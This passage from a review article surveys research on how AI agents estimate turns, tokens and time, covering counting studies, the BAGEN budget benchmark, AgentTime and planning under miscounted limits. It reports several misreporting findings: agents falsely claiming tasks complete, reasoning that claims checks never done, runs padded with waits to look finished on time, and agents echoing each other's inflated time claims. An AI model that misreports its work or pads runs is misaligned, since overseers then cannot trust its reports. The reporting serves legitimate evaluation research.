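Some evidence supports stale answers, though it concerns the stages of a task rather than the turns or tokens left. Wang and colleagues added their tags to a public benchmark in which agents help simulated customers, and worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct tag at least 90% of the time before they had changed anything and at least 87% of the time after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. In the five deployments that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the readable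 wrong tags from that period named a stage the agent had already left.

An agent that reports its turns in the same way would keep repeating an old, higher figure. But the researchers warn that this pattern doesn't prove the model's internal record is out of date. In a second test, which used scripted conversations, the model failed mid-task mostly by giving no report or by making a tool call instead, and relatively rarely by reporting the wrong stage. The newest models did better in the middle of tasks and worse at the end, so a pattern found in one model may not hold for its successor.

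Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, used a similar method to find which skills limit agents in simple games. They gave the agent perfect information of one kind, such as its exact position on a grid, and measured how much more often it succeeded. In some runs they also deleted the old history, since the exact position made it unnecessary. Supplying the next step of a good plan helped consistently, but how much the exact state helped depended on the game and the model. This variation is a good reason to test a countdown on more than one kind of task, although most of their models were fairly small.

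### How far models can count

A Stanford University study shows that models can be bad at counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. They tried each length in turn, starting at one, and did not let the models use tools. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact answer most of the time.

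The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Models usually counted almost perfectly up to their capacity, then accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch of about a tenth of the capacity. Between the 2023 and 2026 models, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
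|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |

Dai and Fan measured Gemini 3.7 Flash at 352 and Claude Fable 5 at 317, each in one setting. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps in the table mean little. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is far larger than that, which shows that newer models can be worse at this. Sonnet 4.5, the model with context anxiety, counts better than most, so unusually weak counting probably isn't why it misjudged its remaining tokens.

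Older figures for the same models are higher. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced the measure as "Stable Counting Capacity" and applied it to 126 model variants. Dai and Fan drew 16 random lengths within 20% of a central value and passed the model if its average error was below 5%. Opus 4 scored 2,176 under that rule, according to the supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*. A model can't pass by repeating one good guess, because that guess would be off by about 10% on average, but it can pass with many near misses. The revised study counts only exact answers.

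When a count exceeds a model's capacity, the model tends to give a round number or miss by a round amount. In one scan, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low. So if an agent's stated turns cluster on numbers such as 50 and 100, it may have tried to count and failed, or it may be guessing from its training. An investigator can tell these apart by checking short runs, where a model that can count should be right.

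Reasoning before the answer didn't help on the whole. In 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They also read 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. One model wrote, "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", and gave 36 for a sequence of 37. So an agent saying it has checked its remaining turns is poor evidence that it has counted them.

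### From identical letters to turns and tokens

Turns are in one respect easier to count than identical letters, because they usually differ. An agent can list what it did in each turn, such as running the tests, reading the source file or editing line 40, while a model halfway through a long row of a's has no way to mark its place. Dai and Fan tested three models on tasks with this advantage. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only about 90 letters, kept a correct running total through 320 updates, the most they tried.

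This suggests a model that lists its turns should be able to keep track of a limit of 30 or even 300. But an agent that repeats the same status check 200 times produces a transcript much more like the row of letters. An agent that states a number without listing anything may do badly even on short runs. When Dai and Fan mixed the target items with other items and asked six openly available models for an immediate answer, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even though the models could easily handle the same counts in a uniform row. Picking tool calls out of a long transcript is more like this mixed task.

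An agent also has other work to do while it counts, but the evidence that this work interferes with counting is weak. Sonnet 5's capacity fell to about two thirds of its usual level when it also had to follow a chain of linked words. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a smaller drop with a different task, but the extra text alone might explain that drop.

An agent could avoid recounting by writing its tally at every turn. If it updates the tally correctly with probability *p* each time and never fixes a mistake, the chance that the tally is still right after *k* turns is *pᵏ*. From the same assumptions, Sinha and colleagues derive how long a model can go before its chance of a perfect record falls to one half:

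*k* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

With 99% accuracy per turn, the chance that the tally is still correct falls to one half after about 69 turns, and with 95% accuracy it does so after about 14. In the main experiment, the accuracy of the best small model, Qwen3-32B, fell below one half within 15 turns, but it was adding two-digit numbers without reasoning, which is harder than subtracting one. GPT-5, the strongest reasoning model tested, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, so a written tally should stay accurate for much longer in current agents that reason.

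An agent can't list the tokens it has used. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which three models estimated the number of tokens in prompts of different lengths. With long prompts, the models kept returning to the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. An agent that underestimates the tokens it has used will overestimate the tokens it has left, which is the opposite of Sonnet 4.5's error. Giving the models a token count improved their estimates, especially when the count appeared close to the question. We would expect this if the errors come partly from failing to find or use a count given much earlier.

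Models make errors even with short texts. *TASE* (2025) tested how well models handle tokens in several languages. Accuracy at counting tokens and at writing to an exact length generally fell as the texts grew, though one of the top models declined little. An exact match is too strict a standard for a budget of 100,000 tokens, so an investigator could instead report the ratio of the stated number of tokens to the true one.

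### The number an agent acts on

An agent's behavior may not match the number it reports. It might correctly answer that it has 18 turns left and then rush to finish as if it had five. A test that scores only the answers would give this agent full marks.

The investigator can estimate how many turns the agent acts as if it has left by replaying the same part of a run with different countdowns. In an invented example, the agent starts to wrap up in 5% of replays when the countdown shows 20 turns, in 20% when it shows ten and in 60% when it shows five. The investigator then replays that part with 18 turns left, but with no countdown and the limit stated only once. If the agent now starts to wrap up in 60% of replays, it is acting as if it has five turns left, an error of −13, regardless of the number it gives when asked.

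Every replay starts from the same point with the same work left, so a difference in the turns or tokens needed to finish can't explain the result. The agent's estimate of that amount could still vary between replays, which is a reason to run many of them. The method also fails if the agent ignores the countdown, because its behavior then can't be used to infer a number. Cognition ran a rough version of this test with its million-token trick, when it changed the limit and watched what the agent did.

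Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for a link between the token counts models state and whether they give up. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, up to 4,095 in the hardest version, which has twelve disks, but every solution fitted within the models' token limits. Other models judged whether the reasoning contained claims that the puzzle was too long to solve in the space available. After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required and divided its answer by the number it had actually used.

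Models that had expressed concern about space overestimated the tokens used on the solution by about 24%, and the others underestimated them by 19%. The researchers conclude that overestimating the tokens needed leads models to give up. But they asked for estimates only after the attempt, and a model that has just called a puzzle too long may give a high estimate to stay consistent. Asking before the attempt would be a better test. The estimates also cover only tokens used on the solution, so they don't show whether the models could accurately report how many they had left.

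Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up, claiming it had too little space, in 73.4% of its failures, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 10.7%. But Sonnet 4.5 still rushed in Cognition's agent, so a low rate on a puzzle doesn't guarantee that a model won't rush in a long coding session.

An agent's reports can also change when the state of its task does not. When Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and told it that another system would do the unfinished step, the share of false reports that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some of these agents may have meant that their own part was done, an ambiguity much like the one in "turns left". An agent can also succeed while describing its situation wrongly, as one GPT-5.5 run did when both of its mid-task reports named the wrong stage.

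A model may internally hold a count that differs from the one it states. In the six openly available models, Dai and Fan could still read a weakened signal of the true count from the early layers after the stated answers had gone wrong. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, likewise recovered the count from the internal activity of two mid-sized models that were giving wrong answers. These models had no unfinished work to excuse, so they seem to have failed to turn the internal signal into an answer. Finding the true number of turns inside an agent that stated a false one therefore doesn't show that the agent lied.

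## Estimating what has been used and what is still needed

A harness can report how many turns or tokens an agent has left, but it can't look up how many the agent will need to finish. That number depends on what the agent does next, and the log shows it only after the run ends.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of whether agents can estimate how many tokens they still need to finish a task. Like some other papers, it calls this amount the "remaining budget", so its finding that models underestimate their remaining budget means that they expect to need fewer tokens than they go on to use. The conference abstract of the same work, *Towards Budget-Aware Agents* (2026), uses the clearer phrase "how much budget remains needed".

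An agent that underestimates how many turns or tokens it has left, as Sonnet 4.5 did in Cognition's account, tends to stop too soon, whereas one that underestimates how many it needs to finish tends to start work that it can't complete within the limit.

### Replaying a run and asking at every turn

Lin and colleagues apply a four-step procedure to recorded runs, so that the tokens an agent uses for estimating don't count toward the task's token total.

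1. The agent works on a task, and the researchers log the tokens it uses in each turn and whether it succeeds.
2. They take the transcript up to the end of turn *k* and add a summary of the tokens used so far and the limit for the whole task.
3. They ask the same model whether it can still finish within the limit. It answers with a range for the additional tokens it needs, or with the word "impossible".
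4. They compare the answer with the log and repeat the question for the next turn.

If the agent had used *Cₖ* tokens by turn *k* and *C* tokens in the whole run, it actually needed *R* = *C* − *Cₖ* more tokens to finish. A run of ten turns yields nine questions, since nothing remains to estimate after the last turn. Each question includes the limit and the tokens already used, so the model can subtract to find how many tokens are left. BAGEN therefore tests only estimates of the tokens still needed, and a model could do well on it without being able to keep track of its own token use.

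The paper describes the recorded runs as having no budget constraint, but according to its appendix, the agent in one of the environments had a 2,500-token budget. This matters most for failed runs, where a limit may have determined how many tokens the agent used.

For runs that succeeded, the score rewards a range [*L*, *H*] that contains the true cost and is narrow:

score = max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) if *L* ≤ *R* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise.

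Suppose the agent needed another 1,000 tokens. A range of 800 to 1,100 contains the true cost and is 300 wide, so it scores 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7. A range of 600 to 900 misses the true cost and scores 0. A range of 400 to 1,600 contains the true cost but also scores 0, because it is wider than the cost itself. A very unsure model therefore gets no credit for a range that accurately reflects its uncertainty. The researchers also report the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true cost, however wide they are.

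They score the yes-or-no part separately, using macro-F1. This measure gives "feasible" and "impossible" each a score that combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases where that answer is correct it catches, then averages the two scores. A model therefore can't get a high score by always giving the more common answer.

| Environment | What the agent does | What it estimates |
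|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | Tokens, with a limit of 2,500 |
| Search-R1 | Answers questions that take several searches | Tokens, with a limit of 3,500 |
| SWE-bench | Fixes reported problems in real software | Tokens, with a limit based on median use |
| Warehouse | Runs a simulated supply business for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

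The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The researchers recorded 128 runs per model in each environment except SWE-bench, where they recorded 64, and set the models to reason little or not at all. More reasoning might change both the estimates and the actual usage.

### Optimism and late alarms

In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the ranges that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. Overestimates became somewhat more common late in the runs but remained less common than underestimates. Gemini and Qwen leaned most toward underestimates, and the two Claude models came closest to an even balance.

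Some of this optimism may be about whether the agent will succeed, rather than how many tokens it will use. The count covers every prediction, apparently including those from failed runs, where the log shows only how many tokens the agent used before the run ended, not how many it needed to finish. Suppose an agent estimates that it needs 500 more tokens to solve a puzzle, then pushes a box into a corner and uses 1,500 without solving it. This counts as an underestimate of 1,000 tokens, although 500 might have been right had the agent avoided the corner. The agent was still too optimistic, but a better sense of how many tokens a move takes wouldn't have helped it.

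Models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

Their answers changed as the work went on, but didn't always improve. Gemini's macro-F1 on Sokoban was 40.0% for answers given after the first turn and 61.9% for answers from all turns, while Qwen's on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%. So asking an agent again halfway through won't necessarily produce a better estimate than it gave at the start.

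A harness could also make its own estimate by assuming that spending will continue at the average rate so far. If the run will last *T* turns, the estimate of what is still needed is (*Cₖ*/*k*)*T* − *Cₖ*. In Warehouse, the models usually beat this formula when they estimated storage space, especially early on, but for money the formula was often as good. The formula has an advantage in Warehouse because every run has a fixed number of turns, whereas an agent fixing a bug doesn't know *T*.

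### What the correlation of 0.35 relates

Lin and colleagues conclude that doing tasks well and estimating the resources they need are largely separate abilities, citing a correlation of about 0.35. But their paper reports that number for three different pairs of measures. In the introduction, it is the correlation between task success and hit rate. In a later passage, it is the correlation between task success and feasibility prediction "across 20 model-environment pairs", although Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves only fifteen pairs. In a third passage, it is the correlation between hit rate and feasibility prediction.

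Only the third description fits the paper's results table. Across the table's fifteen usable pairs, the correlation between hit rate and feasibility macro-F1 is 0.35. Task success correlates a little more strongly with each measure, at about 0.44 for hit rate and 0.45 for feasibility.

The conclusion still holds after the correction, and may even be too cautious. Most of the correlation comes from Qwen, the weakest model at nearly everything. Without its three results, the correlation between task success and hit rate is close to zero, and the correlation between task success and feasibility is about −0.2. Twelve points can't establish much, but there is no sign that the four stronger models estimate better when they complete more tasks. On Search-R1, for example, Opus completed the most tasks (75.8%), but Sonnet's ranges contained the true value more often (36.5% against 23.1%).

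### Stopping runs that will fail

A late warning can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs with Opus and 64% with GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. It would also have lowered task success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

That loss is hard to check because the accompanying table gives a different quantity, the share of questions on which the model wrongly answered "impossible", which ranges from 2.2% to 6.6%. One false alarm ends a run, and the harness queries the model after every turn. If each question carried an independent 2% risk, an otherwise successful run with ten questions would have an 18% chance of being stopped by mistake. False alarms probably cluster in a few difficult runs, so fewer good runs would be lost, but the table doesn't show how many.

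The table's percentages may also be too low. They are supposed to cover only successful runs, but the Warehouse percentages are out of about 1,280 questions, ten for each of the 128 runs, including the half that counted as failures. If only successful runs were included, GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate would be about 27% instead of the table's 13.8%.

Warehouse also accounts for much of the saving. GPT-5.2 would have saved 91% of the tokens in failed Warehouse runs and nothing on Search-R1. Warehouse has no natural failures, because the goal is to make as much money as possible. The researchers created failures by pairing recorded runs with cash targets or resource limits that the runs had not met. The results are more encouraging on SWE-bench, which is closer to how people use agents. No model gave a false alarm there, and the savings ran from 7% for Qwen to 51% for Gemini.

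All of these savings leave out the tokens used to question the agent. A harness that questions the agent after every turn uses those tokens in successful runs too, so the policy makes most sense where failures are common and use many tokens.

### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simpler version of Sokoban. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers. Its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were possible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, more than the model scored before this training.

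The researchers take the quick improvement as a sign that the model already had the ability and needed only calibration, but it may instead have learned a shortcut. A run that has used most of its 2,500 tokens without solving the puzzle will probably fail, and a model could learn that rule without understanding the puzzle. The weak transfer between tasks fits this explanation at least as well. Models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 and tested on the other kept only 17 to 36% of their score on the task they were trained on.

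Ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the actual usage in 10.5% of the feasible cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 37.4%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, raised it to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning also reduced the typical distance between the middle of the range and the actual usage from 54% to 28%.

The abstract's statement that coverage is "capping at 47%" applies only to Sokoban, and only to ranges narrow enough to be useful. A model fine-tuned to put 1,000 tokens on either side of its estimate reached 96.8%, but a range that wide is of little use when the whole task has a limit of 2,500. On other tasks, the same small model reached 56.7% for tokens in Search-R1 and 78.5% for money in Warehouse. Two other small models trained on Sokoban learned to recognize most runs that would fail, but none of their ranges contained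 the true value.

Reinforcement learning failed when the model had not been fine-tuned first, because the model ended up answering "impossible" every time. The scoring rule may explain this. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, while a range could earn up to 1.8 but only if it contained the amount actually needed. A model without fine-tuning rarely produces such a range, so "impossible" was the safer answer, averaging 0.1 points when half the cases are impossible. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce ranges accurate enough to earn points, which reinforcement learning could then improve.

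### Forecasts in minutes

When agents estimate minutes instead of tokens, they usually guess too high rather than too low. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026), a blog post about the AgentTime project, reports tests of Claude Code and Codex on tasks from eighteen benchmarks. The researchers asked each agent how long a task would take, then gave the same task to a fresh session with no time limit and timed it externally. Over 470 sessions, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about three times the actual duration, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about seven times.

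Giving up can't explain why the agents finished ahead of their forecasts, because when the researchers kept only runs that scored at least 95%, the overestimates were still 3.1-fold for Fable and 9.9-fold for Sol.

The forecasts also depended little on the task. In an earlier test, the agents had to rebuild programs by studying compiled versions of them. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both models tended to guess around an hour and a half, and Opus's average forecast was closer because it happened to work for about that long. On its runs of less than 25 minutes, Opus overestimated as much as GPT-5.5 did.

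The researchers plotted the agents' forecasts against true times on logarithmic scales and measured the slope, which is 1 if forecasts rise in proportion to the true time and 0 if the agent always makes the same guess. The slope was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. In a later test with newer models, giving the agents documentation or letting them try out the program first didn't improve their forecasts, and Sol's forecasts became longer.

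In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) had already found large overestimates on much shorter tasks. Models estimated how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from a greeting program to an essay. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o.

Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer, using eleven pairs in which the task labeled harder was quicker. GPT-5 was right on only two. This suggests that it judged duration by difficulty. However, eleven pairs is a small test, and several were close, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1.

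### Judging the time already spent

Estimating how long finished work took should be easier than forecasting, because the evidence is in the transcript. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, the AgentTime paper, tested such estimates by copying each finished session and asking the copies how long the work had taken, removing more information each time.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own session and a tool that gives the elapsed time | Right almost every time |
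| Its own session and its usual tools | Off by a few percent |
| Its own session with the tools switched off | Slightly worse |
| A copy of the transcript, outside the harness | Clearly worse |
| The same copy without any times or timestamps | Error roughly doubled again |

The full version of *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead reports that replaying the transcript leaves estimates largely unchanged. Removing the time cues still increases the typical error fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1. Going by this newer paper, the harness itself probably contributes little beyond the timestamps it leaves in the text.

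Transcripts contain many clues to elapsed time. A test report ends with the number of seconds the tests took, a file listing shows when each file last changed, and program logs put a time on every line. According to the earlier post, many agents searched their transcripts for such clues. The large errors without them came mostly from short questions that an agent had stretched to fill a requested time. If an agent answers in one minute and then waits for nineteen, the wait adds almost no text, so a model without timestamps can't detect it.

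A model without a clock can still estimate elapsed time from the length of the text. In the AgentTime post, transcript length had a correlation of 0.91 with true running time and tracked it more closely than the agents' own estimates did. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models connect length with time by showing six models two chatbot replies and asking which had taken longer to write. The models chose correctly 67 to 92% of the time from the replies alone, and 93 to 100% of the time when they were also given the token counts.

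The researchers then made length a misleading clue by adding timestamps that gave the longer reply the shorter duration, with the timestamps determining the right answer. The two models trained to reason still got at least 94% right when they also had token counts, but the two smallest fell to 16% and 13%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The smallest models were judging duration by the amount of text even when the timestamps contradicted it. A small model whose harness gives it both a token count and an elapsed time may therefore use the wrong one.

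When a user claimed to be in a rush, the models also shortened their answers to easy questions by about a tenth on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. They could do this without any sense of time, since someone who asks for a quick answer normally wants a short one.

A model may not take the time into account even when it is in the prompt. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied conversations in which an agent has looked something up and the user asks about it again later. The agent should check a stock price again after an hour, for example, but can usually reuse its earlier answer about a published regulation. The researchers varied the delay, asked people which response they preferred, and kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly agreed.

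On a scale where guessing would score 50%, the best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none passed 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect, but training on human preferences improved every model the researchers trained.

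These results seem to conflict with AgentTime, where agents with timestamps were nearly exact. But AgentTime asks directly for the elapsed time, so the model knows to look for it. Cheng and colleagues left the model to notice that time mattered. An agent in the middle of a job is in the second situation, and nobody is asking it for the time. (The models in the older study were also weaker.)

Time estimates can spread between agents, so agreement among agents isn't independent evidence that an estimate is right. In AI Village, a project where several leading models have worked together on computers since April 2025, agents were accurate when they had timestamps. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, the gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled across 6,070 pauses that agents chose to take. After an agent read another's estimate, its own was typically within 2 minutes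 of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Once, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third repeated it.

### Working for a requested time

Knowing the time and acting on it are separate skills. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time at any point.

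| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It responded more to the requested time when the work was open-ended, such as improving a program that could always be better, but it still fell short. On one such task, it ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Swapping the two harnesses on a smaller set of tasks left most of the gap between Fable and Astra in place, so the model matters more than the harness.

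A run may last the right amount of time but contain little work. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 included an explicit wait after the agent appeared to have finished. A check of elapsed time alone would count these runs as successes. Early stopping is just as hard to interpret, because Fable had a clock and could have calculated exactly how much time it had left.

### Why token estimates are too low and time estimates too high

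The AgentTime post notes that BAGEN reached "opposite conclusions". One difference is that BAGEN asks agents for estimates partway through their work, while AgentTime asks before they start. But BAGEN also included a pilot in which models forecast their total tokens at the start, and those forecasts were too low as well.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against timing as the cause. In the study, eight models inspected the code for 500 software problems from SWE-bench and estimated how many tokens a fix would take, without attempting it. Every model underestimated, and their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the true amounts. Part of the error is unavoidable, since token use varies between runs. Among four runs on the same problem, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one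 that used the fewest.

That leaves the unit as a more likely cause, though the two studies count tokens differently. Bai and colleagues include the history that the agent resends with every request, while BAGEN counts only new tokens. Resent history grows much faster than the work, so a model that overlooks it will guess far too low, and the underestimates were worst for input. But overlooking resent history can't explain why the models also underestimated their output, which they write only once.

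People often write down how long their work takes, so a model's training data contains many project plans and accounts of a week spent on a bug. It contains far fewer records of how many tokens an agent used. When asked for an estimate in minutes, a model may therefore start from human times, while having no similar reference for tokens.

AgentTime tested this by asking models, across 4,100 sessions, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The estimates for people were three to four times as long as those for the model itself. So the models don't simply repeat human times. Their estimates allow for their greater speed, but not enough. On short tasks, where they overestimated most, their estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for people.

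A model might also underestimate its tokens and overestimate its minutes on the same task. Ignoring the time its tools take, the duration is the number of tokens divided by the speed at which the model writes them. An agent that writes 60,000 tokens at 60 per second takes about 17 minutes. If it expects to write only 30,000 tokens, half the true number, but assumes a speed of 5 per second, it will forecast 100 minutes, six times the true duration. The AgentTime post reports that models tend to underestimate their speed, so the two findings may not conflict.

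A fixed guess could also produce both kinds of error, depending on the size of the task. The table below assumes a model that forecasts 90-minute tasks correctly and whose forecasts have a slope of 0.2, close to the values measured for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its forecast for a task of *t* minutes is then 90 × (*t*/90)^0.2.

| True time | Forecast | Forecast divided by true time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 10 |
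| 20 minutes | 67 minutes | 3.3 |
| 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 1 |
| 8 hours | 126 minutes | 0.26 |

Several results fit a pattern in which estimates vary less than the actual time or tokens used. AgentTime's overestimates were largest on short tasks and disappeared for some tasks of several hours. In Garikaparthi's tests, the small open model OLMo3-7B overestimated easy jobs and underestimated hard ones. GPT-4o overestimated jobs that took seconds but underestimated three of four runs that took about ten minutes. When GPT-5 reasoned more, its median overestimate fell from 7.8-fold to 3.8-fold, mainly because the work took longer, which brought the actual time closer to the estimate. Bai and colleagues found that token forecasts stayed within a narrow range while the true input grew into the millions.

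But a fixed guess doesn't fully explain BAGEN's results. As a run nears its end, the amount still needed shrinks toward zero, so a model with a fixed guess should start to overestimate it. Overestimates did become more common, but underestimates still outnumbered them at every stage. Failed runs may explain this, because an agent that thinks it is about to solve the puzzle will always give a low estimate.

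One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same models the same tasks, ranging from seconds to many hours, and ask for estimates in tokens and in minutes in separate copies of each session, both before the work and during it. They would count new and resent tokens separately and analyze failed runs on their own. If models underestimate tokens and overestimate minutes even on tasks of the same length, the difference comes from the unit. If estimates in both units go from too high to too low as tasks get longer, the errors come from a fixed guess.

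Researchers could test the role of speed by telling some copies of a model how many tokens per second it writes. If the copies had misjudged their speed, their forecasts in minutes should improve, while their forecasts in tokens should stay the same. Researchers could also run the model on hardware that makes it write ten times as fast, without telling it. The writing would take a tenth of the time, but the model would presumably still predict an hour and a half.

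## How a wrong count changes a plan

The best next action often depends on how many turns are left, so an agent with a wrong count may choose badly even if it understands everything else about its task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small game. On each turn the player can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns one point but lands it in a trap that takes away a point on every later turn. The best plan is to wait until the last turn and then jump. The paper concludes that a player that can't tell which turn is the last does best never to jump.

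### Working backward from the last turn

Finite-horizon dynamic programming finds the best plan for a limited number of turns by working backward from the last one. On the last turn, the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward, because nothing comes after it. On the turn before, each action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of playing the last turn well. Repeating the calculation gives the best action with three turns left, then four, and so on.

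Suppose that on each turn an agent can try for a full solution, which works 20% of the time and is worth 1, or hand in a partial answer, which always works and is worth 0.4. Either result ends the task. If the harness stops the agent before it has produced either, the outcome is worth 0. The best expected value with *n* turns left is then

*Vₙ* = max(0.4, 0.2 + 0.8*Vₙ₋₁*), with *V₀* = 0.

Handing in gives 0.4. Trying gives a 20% chance of 1 and an 80% chance of carrying on with one turn fewer. On the last turn, trying is worth only 0.2, so the agent should hand in. With two turns left, trying is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, which beats 0.4, and trying remains better for any larger number. The best plan is therefore to keep trying until the last turn and then hand in the partial answer. All *n* − 1 tries fail with probability 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, in which case the agent gets 0.4 instead of 1, so

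*Vₙ* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

An agent with a wrong count follows the same plan but hands in at the wrong time, or never.

| Turns truly left | Turns the agent believes it has | What happens | Expected value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | It tries twice, then hands in | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 11 or more | It tries ten times and never hands in | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2 | It tries once, then hands in | 0.52 | 0.62 |
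| 3 | 10 | It tries three times and never hands in | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety resembles the case in the first row, where the agent settles for less with most of its turns unused. In this example, larger underestimates do more harm, while every overestimate does the same harm, because the agent misses its chance to hand in its work whether it is wrong by one turn or by fifty. An overestimate matters less when many turns are left, because the agent will probably have solved the task before the limit.

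However, whether overcounting or undercounting the turns left does more harm depends on the task. Pardo and colleagues also describe a driver stuck behind a line of cars. Waiting moves the driver forward half the time. Overtaking does so 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. Suppose the exit is one place ahead and the car stays put in the remaining 10% of cases. With one turn left, the driver should overtake. With two, it should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which gives it a 90% chance of reaching the exit. Overcounting does more harm here, because a driver that mistakes one turn for two waits and its chance falls from 80% to 50%, while one that mistakes two turns for one overtakes at once and still has an 88% chance.

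### When a cutoff leaves damage

So far, running out of turns has had a value of 0, the same as never starting. But an agent that stops halfway through renaming a function across forty files may leave a program that no longer runs. If that damage reduces the value by *d*, an agent that has three turns but believes it has ten has an expected value of 0.49 − 0.51*d*. This is 0.23 when *d* is 0.5. When *d* is 1 it is slightly below zero, and in that case the user would have done better not to run the agent. The damage doesn't affect an agent that underestimates its turns, because it always hands something in. Once *d* exceeds about 0.34, mistaking three turns for ten lowers the expected value more than mistaking ten for three.

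Damage also affects what an agent should do when it doesn't know its limit. In the example without damage, the agent should try once more before handing in if the chance that this is its last turn is below 37.5%. With damage of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 17%. An unsure agent working on files that matter should therefore stop sooner, and its early stop isn't evidence of a miscount.

### Exploring, checking, saving and asking

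Information is useful only if there are turns left to use it. Psychologists study this with the Horizon Task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes. People choose between two slot machines, and after some instructed trials they get either one free choice or six. Suppose one machine always pays 50 points and the other pays a fixed amount that is equally likely to be 80 or 10. The unknown machine's expected payout is 45, so someone with one choice should take the 50. Someone with six choices should try the unknown machine first and then stay with the better one, for an expected total of 370 points instead of the 300 from always taking the 50.

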